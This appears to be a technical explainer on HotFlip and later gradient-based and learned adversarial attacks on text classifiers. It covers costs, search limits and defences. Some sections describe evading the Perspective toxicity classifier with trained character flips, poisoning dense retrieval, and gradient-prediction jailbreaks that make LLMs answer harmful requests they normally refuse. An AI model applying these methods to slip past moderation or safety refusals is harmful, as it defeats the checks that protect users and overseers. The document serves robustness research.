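Ebrahimi and colleagues report on their conference poster that training on real altered texts is also more effective than training with the noise that Miyato and colleagues added to embeddings. Miyato and colleagues had not proposed this noise as a defence.

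The success rate of 69.32% is still high, according to the poster because the attacks used in training and testing differ. The shortcut scores each flip as if it were the only one, so the chosen flips may work against each other. For example, the invented positive review "good, not dull" becomes more negative if "not" is replaced with "very" or if "dull" is replaced with "good", but making both flips gives "good, very good". A beam search calculates a new gradient after each flip, so it can avoid such a combination.

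The classifier was therefore trained on a weaker attack than the one it was later tested against. Training changed up to 20% of the characters in each text, twice the attacker's limit, but this did not make up for the poorer choice of flips. Training also used only flips, while the attacker could insert and delete characters too, which may be another reason for the high success rate.

### Flipping whole words

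HotFlip works the same way on a model that reads whole words, with the vocabulary in place of the alphabet. The difficulty is preserving the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 1,821 of them in its test set. A flip had to satisfy three constraints:

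- The cosine similarity of the two words' vectors had to exceed a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.8. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The original could not be a stop word, meaning a very common word such as "the", and the replacement could not be another form of the same word.

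In the toy vocabulary, the cosine similarity to "good" is 0.95 for "fine" and −0.94 for "dull", so the similarity constraint rules out the flip to "dull", which scores 2.31, and leaves the flip to "fine", which scores 0.58. Real word vectors do not separate opposites so neatly. The researchers found that "good" and "bad" were very similar in word2vec, a widely used set of vectors, so they switched to a version adjusted during training on the film reviews.

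Under these constraints HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, from 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Five crowd workers judged each example, and for 32 of the 41 at least four of them agreed that the change had not altered the sentiment. In several examples HotFlip replaced a positive word in a negative review with an even more positive one. One review called "enigma" a good name for a movie "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and changing "good" to "terrific" switched the classifier's label to positive, although a human reader would hear the same sarcasm in both versions.

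In the paper's abstract, Ebrahimi and colleagues present this as a demonstration that HotFlip can attack word-level classifiers, but they acknowledge in their poster that the attack fails in most cases. The constraints seem to be the main reason. When the researchers instead let the attacker misspell one word, so that the model treated it as its special token for unknown words, the attack succeeded 22.1% of the time with only one flip, about ten times the rate under the constraints.

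Later work found the same trade-off. Michel and colleagues attacked a French-to-English translation system by replacing one word per sentence, first with any word in the vocabulary and then only with one of the original word's ten nearest neighbours. They measured the results with chrF, which compares texts by their overlapping character sequences. The restriction reduced the damage to the translation from 25.6% to 15.2%, but raised the similarity between the altered and original French sentences only from 74.3 to 77.6. They had also expected the first-order estimate to be more accurate for nearby words, but any benefit from this was too small to make up for the loss of stronger replacements.

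The documentation of TextAttack, a Python toolkit that implements published attacks on text models, describes a more drastic case. Its developers examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms and found that many of the replacements changed the meaning. After they tightened the constraints to match human judgements, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

Flips that rarely work as attacks can still be useful in training, where they do not have to change the prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped one word in each training sentence that had a flip satisfying the constraints, and the error rate on clean sentences fell from 13.95% to 12.90%. Training with unknown words lowered it only to 13.57% but cut the success rate of the misspelling attack from 22.1% to 9.2%. Loosening the similarity threshold to 0.6 produced more flips of lower quality and made the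 classifier less accurate.

### The versions in AllenNLP and TextAttack

Many people will encounter HotFlip through software toolkits, whose versions differ from the original in ways that affect the results. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) added a word-level version to AllenNLP, a library for building language models. This version is meant to help users understand a model's predictions, so it raises the loss for the label the model predicts, whether or not that label is correct.

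This version first picks the word with the longest gradient vector, then replaces it with the word that has the best first-order estimate at that position. It repeats this until the prediction changes, never changing the same position twice. Choosing the position first is simpler than comparing all flips, but a long gradient is useful only if some replacement word lies in the right direction. Suppose the toy review contained a second "good" with the gradient (0, 1.5). Its length is 1.5, compared with 1.3 for the original "good", so AllenNLP would choose the second one. The best flip there, to "dull", scores 0.45, while the flip at the other position scores 2.31.

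The AllenNLP version also drops the constraints on meaning. In Wallace and colleagues' example, "I would recommend it to anyone!" becomes "I would recommend it to inadequate!", and the prediction changes from positive to negative. A user can see from this that the classifier reacts strongly to single words, but no one would write the new sentence. The toolkit also has a targeted version, which looks for flips that lead to a particular prediction. Wallace and colleagues describe this as answering "an almost counterfactual question".

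Some models build word vectors from characters and have no embedding matrix for whole words. For these, the toolkit runs a list of words through the layers that process each word on its own, before any context is added, and stores the results as a substitute matrix. AllenNLP's documentation says the list is limited to 5,000 words by default to save memory, so the attack can miss a good replacement that is not on the list. AllenNLP has since gone into maintenance mode, and its developers promised to fix bugs only until December 2022.

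The settings in TextAttack's recipe for the word-level attack are closer to the original. The recipe allows at most two changed words, requires a similarity of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech, leaves stop words alone and sets the beam width to 10. However, TextAttack checks similarity and part of speech at a later step. Its scoring code calculates the gradient difference for every word at every position and, with the recipe's settings, passes on only the single best flip. The main attack code then checks that flip against the two constraints. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the constraints when choosing the flip, so their attacker could use the best flip among those allowed.

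In the toy example, TextAttack would select "dull" and reject it for being too dissimilar to "good". The search would then stop because no candidates remained, although "fine" would have passed. The beam width of 10 also has no effect, because the search starts from one text and each text produces at most one new text. A low success rate for this recipe is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist HotFlip. A user can reduce both problems by raising the number of flips that the scoring code returns.

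TextAttack's developers still maintain the toolkit and published a new version in August 2026. But its gradient-based flips work only on the toolkit's own LSTM classifier, because TextAttack requires a model that reads whole words. Attacks on models that read pieces of words need other code.

OpenAttack, another toolkit, includes an attack called HotFlip that uses no gradient. It goes through the text word by word, tries each substitute from a list, and stops when the prediction changes. It needs only the model's predictions, so it is a black-box attack. The code edits the text's list of words in place, so the last substitute it tries for each word stays in the text when it moves on to the next word.

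## Why the search stays slow: repeated passes, imperfect estimates and interacting flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues called HotFlip "efficient". A year later, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, listed it among the greedy attacks on text and called greedy methods "usually slow". Both descriptions are fair, because HotFlip is fast compared with running the model on every possible flip but slow compared with calculating the gradient once.

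### Counting the passes

An attack on a 200-character text might use an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 flips. At each of the 20 steps, HotFlip runs a forward and a backward pass on each of the ten texts in the beam, for a total of about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. An exhaustive search with the same beam would try 200 × 70 = 14,000 flips on each of those texts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
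|---|---|---|
| One gradient, best 20 flips applied at once | 1 | 1 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 20 | 20 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Running the model on every flip, beam of 10 | 2,800,000 | 0 |

If a forward and a backward pass together take three times as long as a forward pass alone, HotFlip's beam search, which uses 200 such pairs, takes as long as 600 forward passes. That is about 1/4,700 as long as exhaustive testing, but 200 times as long as the one-gradient shortcut that Ebrahimi and colleagues used in training. They trained their classifier on 108,000 news stories, so running the beam search on every story would add 21.6 million pairs of passes to each round of training. Including insertions and deletions would take longer still, because they take n times as long to generate as flips, where n is the maximum number of characters in a word.

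If the attacker may change 10% of the characters, doubling the length of the text at least quadruples the computation the search needs, because the attacker can make twice as many flips and each pass has twice as much text to process.

A larger vocabulary increases the computation HotFlip needs to score flips after each pass, but not the number of passes. Ebrahimi and colleagues represented each character with a vector of 25 numbers, so scoring every flip in the 200-character text takes about 350,000 multiplications. With the vocabulary and embeddings of Qwen3.5-0.8B, scoring every flip in a 200-token text takes about 51 billion multiplications. Each pass also takes longer in a larger model. When the attacker picks the highest of 50 million estimates instead of 14,000, there are many more chances of choosing a badly overestimated flip.

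### Why one gradient is not enough

Lei and colleagues prove that if the model were linear, each position would make a fixed contribution to the score, whatever the attacker changed elsewhere. The attacker could then pick the 20 largest contributions from a single gradient. They give several reasons why this fails in practice. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp bend. The gradient also describes the model only very close to the original text, while even synonyms can have vectors that are far apart.

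For example, suppose a convolutional classifier scores how positive the text "a superb cast, a clever plot, a happy ending" is by adding the outputs of two pattern detectors. The first detector responds to praise, with 0.9 for "superb", 0.8 for "clever" and 0.1 for any other word, and the network keeps only its highest response in the text, a step called max-pooling. The second detector gives 0.3 for "happy" and 0 for any other word. The positive score is therefore 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The attacker wants to lower it by replacing "superb", "clever" and "happy" with neutral words. Assume that each detector's response is linear in the word's vector, so that only the max-pooling can make the estimate wrong.

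| Words replaced | Fall estimated from the first gradient | True fall |
|---|---|---|
| clever | 0 | 0 |
| happy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| superb | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| superb and happy | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| superb and clever | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The gradient for the praise detector passes only through its highest response. When "superb" is replaced, "clever" takes over as the highest response at 0.8, so the gradient overestimates the effect of the flip eightfold. If an attacker makes the two best flips from the first gradient, replacing "superb" and "happy", the score falls by 0.4. If the attacker instead recalculates the gradient after replacing "superb", it passes through "clever", and replacing that word next lowers the score by 0.8 in total.

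The new gradient is useful, but the attacker can't calculate it before choosing the first flip. A graphics processor can handle the ten texts of a beam at the same time, but the 20 steps have to run one after another. This slows exhaustive testing less, because the thousands of runs within a step don't depend on each other. That probably helps explain why HotFlip was only about 85 times faster in Ebrahimi and colleagues' own test, a much smaller gap than you would expect from the number of passes.

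The best pair of flips in the table also leaves out the best single flip. A greedy search that ran the model on every flip would start with "happy", which lowers the score by 0.3, and would end at 0.4. HotFlip does better here only because its estimate for "superb" is wrong. With a beam of two, this search would also keep "superb" and find the better pair, using about twice the computation at the second step. But in a longer text, a flip that is useful only in combination could rank far below tenth place.

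### How many attacks the search misses

Researchers have measured how often HotFlip misses an attack that exists by comparing it with exhaustive search on problems small enough to search completely. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed each character only one replacement, a neighbouring key on the keyboard, and each word only synonyms from a paraphrase database. They let the attacker make up to three changes in film reviews and two in news stories. The last column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

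| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive search | Vulnerable texts that HotFlip missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 10% |
| Film reviews, characters | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 38% |
| News, characters | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 42% |
| Film reviews, characters, trained on HotFlip's attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 92% |

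HotFlip missed few attacks on words, probably because there were few to choose from. The largest set for one sentence had 5,136 variants, compared with 1,436,026 for characters. Interacting flips don't explain some of the misses, because a single flip would have been enough. Changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" switched the prediction from negative to positive, but HotFlip found no successful attack on this sentence. Its estimates must have been higher for other typos.

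The last row matters most to anyone using HotFlip to test a defence. After the classifier was trained on HotFlip's attacks, those attacks almost always failed, but exhaustive search still found a successful attack on about two thirds of the reviews the classifier got right.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, found similar gaps when they combined two kinds of edit, allowing one deletion and one keyboard typo in each film review. A character-level classifier's accuracy fell from 77.0% on clean reviews to 50.7% under HotFlip and 25.8% under exhaustive search, so HotFlip missed about half of the vulnerable reviews. When they trained a classifier to resist insertions and typos, replacing HotFlip with an explicit search for the worst insertion raised accuracy under exhaustive attack from 44.7% to 55.2%.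 But exhaustive search soon becomes impractical, because four deletions and one typo in a 300-character text give about 20 billion variants.

A defender can sometimes avoid the search. Huang and colleagues enclose all the permitted changes in one region of embedding space and calculate upper and lower bounds on every value the network computes. This takes two forward passes, however many flips the attacker may make. A film-review classifier trained with these bounds kept 73.1% accuracy under exhaustive search, although its accuracy on clean text fell to 74.2%. The bounds are too loose to be useful for most ordinarily trained networks, and Huang and colleagues tested only shallow ones.

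### Gradients made to mislead

A model's developer can also make the estimates worse on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, 2020) trained a small second network, called a facade, and added its output to a BERT classifier's. The facade gives nearly equal scores to all labels, so it hardly affects the prediction, but it has very large gradients on input tokens its designers choose.

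A function can be steep even if its value never changes much. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a smoother function would barely change that function's value but would dominate its gradient.

The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of sentiment examples. Wang and colleagues then attacked both models with AllenNLP Interpret's version of HotFlip, which always flips the word with the largest gradient. When the facade put its large gradients on the first word, the attack usually wasted its first flip there. The attack needed only one flip on 31.7% of sentiment examples with the original model, and two flips on 31.4% with the merged model.

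A facade that concentrated the gradient on stop words hindered the attack more, because the attack tried flipping them all before it reached the words that mattered. In the strongest version, which also trained the original model to have small gradients, the attack needed an average of 6.6 flips on the sentiment task. The numbers might differ for the original form of HotFlip, but it depends on the same gradients. An attack that only queries the model would be unaffected.

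These models were built to have misleading gradients, so they are weak evidence of how wrong gradients usually are. But they show that two models can agree on nearly every prediction and still differ greatly in how many passes a gradient attack needs.

### When greedy search is good enough

Even with perfect estimates, the attacker would still have to account for how flips interact. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best combination of flips is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which none is known. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. They represent each number as a word with a replacement worth zero, so choosing which words to replace is the same as choosing which numbers to leave out.

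Greedy search can still come close if the problem has a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest score for the attacker's target label that replacements at the positions in S can produce. The function f is submodular if, for every set X contained in a larger set Y, and every position s outside Y,

$$f(X\cup\{s\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{s\})-f(Y).$$

In words, opening another position to change never helps more after the attacker has opened others than before. The "superb" example breaks this rule if f measures the fall in the positive score, because replacing "clever" doesn't lower the score at first but lowers it by 0.7 after the attacker has replaced "superb".

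A short argument gives the guarantee. Suppose the attacker may change m positions, and call the distance between the current score and the best reachable score the gap. Adding all m positions of the best solution would close the gap. With diminishing returns, adding them together gains no more than the sum of what each would gain alone, so at least one of them must close 1/m of the gap. Greedy search picks a position at least that good, which leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of the gap. After m steps, the remaining fraction is at most

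$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^m \le \frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37.$$

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. This may not be enough to change the prediction. If the score has to rise by 0.8 and the best combination raises it by 1.0, greedy search is only guaranteed to raise it by about 0.63.

Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of classifier:

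- A convolutional network with max-pooling, in which the detectors' windows do not overlap and the output weights are never negative. Every permitted replacement must raise each detector's response or leave it unchanged. The network has no dropout and no softmax, the last step that turns scores into probabilities.
- A recurrent network whose internal state is a single number. The weight that carries the state from word to word and the output weight must be positive, and the activation function must never decrease and never get steeper.

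The proof for the convolutional network relies on a raised response adding only the amount by which it exceeds the current highest response. The higher the current highest response, the less a new flip can add. The theorem excludes attacks that lower responses, as in the "superb" example, because they show the opposite pattern.

These conditions are strict. ReLU fails the condition on activation functions because it gets steeper at zero, and tanh, another common activation function, meets it only for positive inputs. The networks Lei and colleagues tested did not meet all the conditions either, since their LSTM had 512 hidden units and their convolutional network used dropout during the attack.

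The proofs do not cover transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. A transformer mixes the vectors of different words using weights calculated from the words themselves, a step called attention. Replacing one word can therefore change how much every other word counts, in either direction, so a flip may become more valuable after another flip. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be "approximately submodular", since greedy search did well in their tests. This seems plausible for short texts, but on the longer Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, greedy search succeeded on 63.2% of texts, compared with 74.9% for the best method.

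The 63% guarantee also assumes that the attacker measures each gain exactly and can revise earlier replacements when adding a position. HotFlip estimates the gains and keeps the flips it has made, so the guarantee does not apply to it even when f is submodular.

Lei and colleagues' attack handles some interactions directly. It uses the gradient only to choose five words, then runs the model on combinations of their permitted replacements. Lei and colleagues compared it with a greedy search that runs the model on one replacement at a time, and with a method that chooses all replacements from the first-order estimate, which is how they describe Gong and colleagues' method. All three could change up to 20% of the words and used the same lists of replacements.

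| Texts | Greedy, running the model | First-order estimate alone | Gradient chooses words, model tests combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The combined method took between a fifth and a third of the greedy search's time. Part of its lead may come from the dropout, which adds random noise to the classifier's output. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise can hide the effect of one changed word more easily than the effect of five changed words.

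### Search methods with similar numbers of queries

Comparisons at a similar number of queries suggest how much a better search can gain. Yoo and colleagues kept the permitted replacements fixed and varied only the search. Some of their methods first rank the words by importance, then go through the list once and make the best replacement for each word. The number of queries these methods need grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for greedy and beam search it grows with the square of the length. The table shows their results for BERT on short film reviews, with replacements from HowNet.

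| Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words ranked by length of gradient | 56.6% | 46 |
| Words in random order | 48.8% | 49 |
| Words ranked by the effect of masking them | 53.6% | 58 |
| Words ranked by masking and best replacement | 73.6% | 205 |
| Greedy | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 |

Particle swarm optimisation keeps 60 altered texts and repeatedly mixes each with the best ones found so far. At about 50 queries, ranking by gradient beat a random order by eight percentage points. At about 200, greedy search beat the more elaborate ranking by five. Increasing the number of queries nearly tenfold from there added less than four points. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries for the film and Yelp reviews, the ranking methods led at low caps, but greedy and beam search overtook them at higher ones.

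Berger, Riezler and colleagues argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) that such tests are too easy to separate good searches from bad ones. Under the strictest word-vector rules, the average word had only 0.72 permitted replacements, so there was almost nothing to search. Four methods that used 30 to 35 queries per film review had success rates between 17.0% and 20.6%. One of them, which estimated a gradient from the model's outputs, did no better than plain greedy search.

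When Berger and colleagues dropped the rules and allowed any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours to replace it, greedy search succeeded on every review with an average of 1,112 queries. A simpler method, which picked words at random and kept any change that helped, succeeded on 98.7% of reviews with only 16 queries. The main benefit of greedy search's extra queries was that it changed only 9.2% of the words, compared with 37.5% for the random method.

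Newer black-box methods make a similar tradeoff. The selection methods in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) need at most a quarter as many queries as two earlier greedy attacks, but change two to four times as much of the text. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can estimate gradients, but this takes many queries, according to *LBA* (2026).

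### Starting again with every text

All of these searches start from scratch on each new text. HotFlip keeps only its beam during a search and discards it at the end. If it used 200 pairs of forward and backward passes on one film review, it uses as many on the next, even if the same flips would work there.

The same is true of black-box searches that treat each text separately. *FlipJev* (2026) describes an attack that adds a short text to an email to change a model's decision about it. A search of 2,000 queries for one email takes 1.5 to 2.6 minutes and costs about $0.10. For 1,000 emails, such searches would cost about $100 and take 25 to 43 hours if run one after another. A single search for an addition that works on many emails is limited to 5,000 queries, only two and a half times the limit for one email.

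## Learning to skip the search: trained attackers from 2018 and predicted gradients in 2026

Instead of starting every search from scratch, an attacker can do some of the work in advance, by training a second model to predict which flips a search would choose or what the gradient would be. (A simpler way to reuse past attacks is to keep a list of the words that worked.)

Training only saves time if there are enough texts to attack. If it takes time T, and the attack then takes $t_{\text{new}}$ per text instead of $t_{\text{old}}$, the attacker breaks even after

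$$N=\frac{T}{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{new}}}$$

texts. For example, an hour of training that cuts the time per text from 2 seconds to 0.1 pays for itself after about 1,900 texts.

### The Gumbel attack

In 2018, Yang and colleagues published an attack that searches for word substitutions and another that learns to make them. The first, a greedy attack, masks each word of a text in turn to find the k words that most affect the classifier's output, then tries every word in a short dictionary at each of those positions. With a 500-word dictionary, changing two words in a 326-word review, the average length in their IMDB data, takes 326 + 2 × 500 = 1,326 forward passes.

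The Gumbel attack replaces both steps with trained networks. One network gives each position a probability of being worth changing, and the other gives each dictionary word a probability of being the best replacement there. After training, the attack doesn't run the classifier.

Training these networks is difficult because choosing a word is all or nothing. A small change in a network's numbers usually leaves the chosen word the same, so there is no useful gradient to train on. Yang and colleagues therefore feed the classifier a weighted mixture of word vectors during training. A word with probability $p_i$ gets a weight proportional to

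$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_i+\varepsilon_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise that makes the training try different words, and τ controls how close the mixture is to a single word. At τ = 0.5, the value they used, two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would get weights of 0.94 and 0.06 if there were no noise. The weights vary smoothly, so the classifier's gradient can pass through them to the networks. When attacking, the networks simply pick the most probable word.

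The learned Gumbel attack was much weaker than the greedy attack. With two words changed, it lowered the classifier's accuracy on film reviews by 25 percentage points, compared with 75 for the greedy attack. On questions and answers from Yahoo, the Gumbel attack did worse than a method that required no training and picked the words with the largest gradients, then replaced them using Papernot and colleagues' sign rule.

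In the 2020 journal version, Yang and colleagues report that the Gumbel attack was the fastest of the methods they timed, even with its training time divided among the test texts. The test sets had 7,600 to 60,000 texts, so the attack's speed would compare less favorably with only a few hundred. The Gumbel attack also requires choosing the number of changes before training, whereas a search can stop as soon as the prediction changes.

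### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a network on HotFlip's choices. They attacked a toxic-comment classifier, using a dataset of 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, 9.5% of them labeled "toxic".

They first ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training data, flipping characters until the classifier gave the "toxic" label a probability below 0.15. Each flip became a training example, consisting of the text just before the flip (including any earlier flips), the position HotFlip chose and the new character. In the Soweto example, the input would be the original story, and the answer would be the position of the "d" in "mood" and the letter "P".

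The network reads the text with an LSTM that runs in both directions. At every position, one small network scores how good it would be to flip the character there, and another gives a probability for each of 96 possible new characters. If HotFlip chose position j and character c, the training loss is

$$-\log P(j)-\log P(c\mid j),$$

so the network learns to give high probability to both choices. To attack a text, it makes the most probable flip, reads the new text and makes the next one. It needs neither a gradient nor a beam, although the attacker still has to run the classifier to find out when the prediction has changed.

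Gil and colleagues trained three networks, which they call DistFlip. DistFlip-5 and DistFlip-10 imitate HotFlip with beams of 5 and 10. DistFlip+ imitates HotFlip+, a slower search that deals with the errors in HotFlip's estimates by testing many flips exactly. HotFlip+ uses the gradient to discard unpromising flips, runs the classifier on the rest, and keeps a beam of the three texts with the lowest toxicity scores.

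The table shows the average number of flips needed to change the classifier's prediction. The third column leaves out the roughly 15% of comments that are mostly repeated profanities, which need many flips. The times are multiples of DistFlip+'s time.

| Method | Flips, all texts | Flips, easier 85% | Time per flip | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 | 1 |
| DistFlip-10 | 7.5 | 2.27 | 1 | 1.48 |
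| DistFlip-5 | 8.6 | 2.30 | 1 | 1.7 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 168.8 | 108 |
| HotFlip, b = 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 43.3 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip, b = 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 21.3 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 6.1 | 16.7 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | – | – |

DistFlip takes 12 milliseconds per flip on the graphics card Gil and colleagues used, so DistFlip+ takes about 0.06 seconds per text. HotFlip with a beam of 10 takes about 2.3 seconds, and HotFlip+ takes about 6.5. DistFlip+ is 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with either beam size, though it makes slightly more flips.

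Narrowing the beam saves little time. Greedy HotFlip is 3.5 times faster per flip than a beam of 5, but it needs three times as many flips, so it takes only 14% less time per text. The extra flips come almost entirely from the difficult comments. Based on the averages, greedy search probably needs about 80 flips on those comments and a beam of 5 about 18, while the two need nearly the same number on easier comments. An attacker could therefore try greedy search first and widen the beam only for the difficult texts.

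This also reduces the trained network's advantage on ordinary texts. If the time per flip is the same on the easier comments, DistFlip+ is about seven times faster than greedy HotFlip there, rather than 39 times.

None of the networks matched the search it learned from. DistFlip+ needed 5.05 flips compared with 3.2 for HotFlip+, and DistFlip-5 needed nearly twice as many as HotFlip with a beam of 5. But the network trained on the best search did best, and it is no slower to run than the other two. An attacker can therefore use a very slow search to produce the training examples, because the trained network doesn't need to repeat it.

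### What the training costs

The times in the table exclude training. Gil and colleagues generated about 64,000 training examples for DistFlip-5, 62,000 for DistFlip-10 and 46,000 for DistFlip+, which has fewer because HotFlip+ needs fewer flips. At 168.8 × 12 milliseconds per flip, generating 46,000 flips with HotFlip+ takes about 26 hours. DistFlip+ would start saving time over HotFlip with a beam of 10 after about 41,000 texts, and later if the time to train the network is included.

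The examples for DistFlip-5 would take about 4.5 hours to generate, and that network would break even with HotFlip at the same beam width after about 15,000 texts. Ordinary HotFlip would therefore be quicker for a one-off test of a classifier on a thousand comments. The trained networks suit someone who attacks texts continually or wants new altered texts in every round of a classifier's training.

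Gil and colleagues describe their method as a way to distil any white-box attack into a network. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) says this remains to be verified, which seems fair, since Gil and colleagues tested only character flips on one kind of classifier. Character flips are probably a favourable case, because the network chooses from only 96 characters and misspelling an offensive word is useful in many comments.

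### Attacking a classifier without its gradients

The trained network doesn't need the attacked model's gradients, so it can also attack a model that the attacker can't inspect. Gil and colleagues tried this on Perspective, a Google service that returns the probability that a comment is toxic. They treated a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.7, non-toxic if it scored below 0.3, and uncertain in between.

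They used DistFlip+ to alter each of 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled it toxic, which took an average of 5.0 flips. Perspective's average score for the comments fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and the label changed from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic for 42% of them.

The flips were chosen without using Perspective, so the result shows that both classifiers share some weaknesses. However, the 42% includes comments that only became uncertain, and the average score after the attack is just below the threshold for "toxic". Gil and colleagues also did not compare DistFlip+ with simple typos in the offensive words. The random flips in their table are a poor substitute because most of them land on harmless words.

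Readers still recognised most of the altered comments as toxic. Gil and colleagues showed 150 comments to five annotators, who marked 89.8% of the original toxic comments as toxic and 87.6% of those altered by DistFlip-5.

### A generator that rewrites the whole text

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* goes further and trains a network to write an altered version of a whole review. The network learns to reproduce the review while making the classifier misclassify it, and its training uses the same kind of word mixtures as the Gumbel attack. The developers timed it against three search-based attacks on short Yelp reviews, adjusting each attack to lower the classifier's accuracy to roughly 70–80%.

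| Attack | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues' one-by-one replacement | 1.2 |
| TextFooler, a black-box synonym attack | 1.0 |
| HotFlip | 0.3 |
| Trained generator | 0.03 |

HotFlip was the fastest of the searches, and the generator was ten times faster than HotFlip, not counting training time. The generator's reviews also stayed closer in meaning to the originals, scoring 74.6 on a similarity measure based on sentence vectors. HotFlip's reviews scored 38.1 and often contained unrelated words.

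The generator's developers also used it to train a classifier, raising its accuracy under HotFlip from 75.3% to 97.1%. Most of the improvement didn't carry over to TextFooler, a different attack, under which accuracy rose only from 73.6% to 76.5%.

HotFlip's running time depends heavily on the task. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) measured how long it takes to build a passage that misleads a search system, timing the preparation and the search separately. For a given version of the attack, the total time depended only on the retrieval model and the size of the dataset. Timing the two stages separately would also show how much of a trained attack's work happens before it attacks the first text.

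### Predicting the gradient

Another way to save time is to keep the gradient attack but avoid the backward pass. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, predict the gradient from the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers that the model holds for each token partway through a forward pass. Their prediction is linear:

$$\hat g = A h + b,$$

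where h is the hidden state and $\hat g$ is the predicted gradient at the input embeddings. The matrix A and the vector b stay the same for every text, so each prediction takes only one matrix multiplication.

To find A and b, Ciosek and colleagues run ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts and record the hidden states and gradients. They then fit a linear regression. The best linear fit is

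$$A=\mathrm{Cov}(g,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,h)^{-1},\qquad b=\bar g-A\bar h,$$

where the bars mark averages. If g and h were single numbers, this would be the usual line of best fit through a scatter plot. In practice they add a small penalty on large entries in A to keep the fit stable.

Ciosek and colleagues prove that in an idealised, infinitely wide network, under some further assumptions, no predictor based on the hidden state has a smaller average squared error than the one their formula gives. For real networks, the formula gives only the best linear predictor, and its accuracy has to be measured in experiments.

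They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. The attacks are meant to make a model answer harmful requests that it normally refuses, and the requests came from the HarmBench and JailbreakBench benchmarks. In the first experiments, they moved the embedding vectors without rounding them. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on HarmBench with the sign method and with repeated smaller steps.

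| Steps | Success rate, exact gradient | Success rate, predicted | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 16.5% | 6.5% | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 32.4% | 6.5% | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.9% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The first row contains the paper's main result, an increase of 532% in successful attacks per second. The number of attempts per second rose even more, from 5.1 to 60.5. Skipping the backward pass probably accounts for only part of this increase. The hidden state comes from a middle layer, so the forward pass can also stop there.

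With predicted gradients, the success rate per attempt fell by almost half, so the attacker would succeed on about half as many requests from a fixed set. The timing covers only the calculation of the altered embeddings, not the check on whether the model gave a harmful answer, and predicted gradients produce more failed attempts to check for each success. By the figures in the first row, the exact gradient would give more successes per second if each check took longer than about 0.2 seconds.

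Taking more steps nearly tripled the success rate with exact gradients but didn't help with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that prediction errors build up from step to step. On JailbreakBench, where they had only 50 test requests per model, attacks with predicted gradients never succeeded against Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B.

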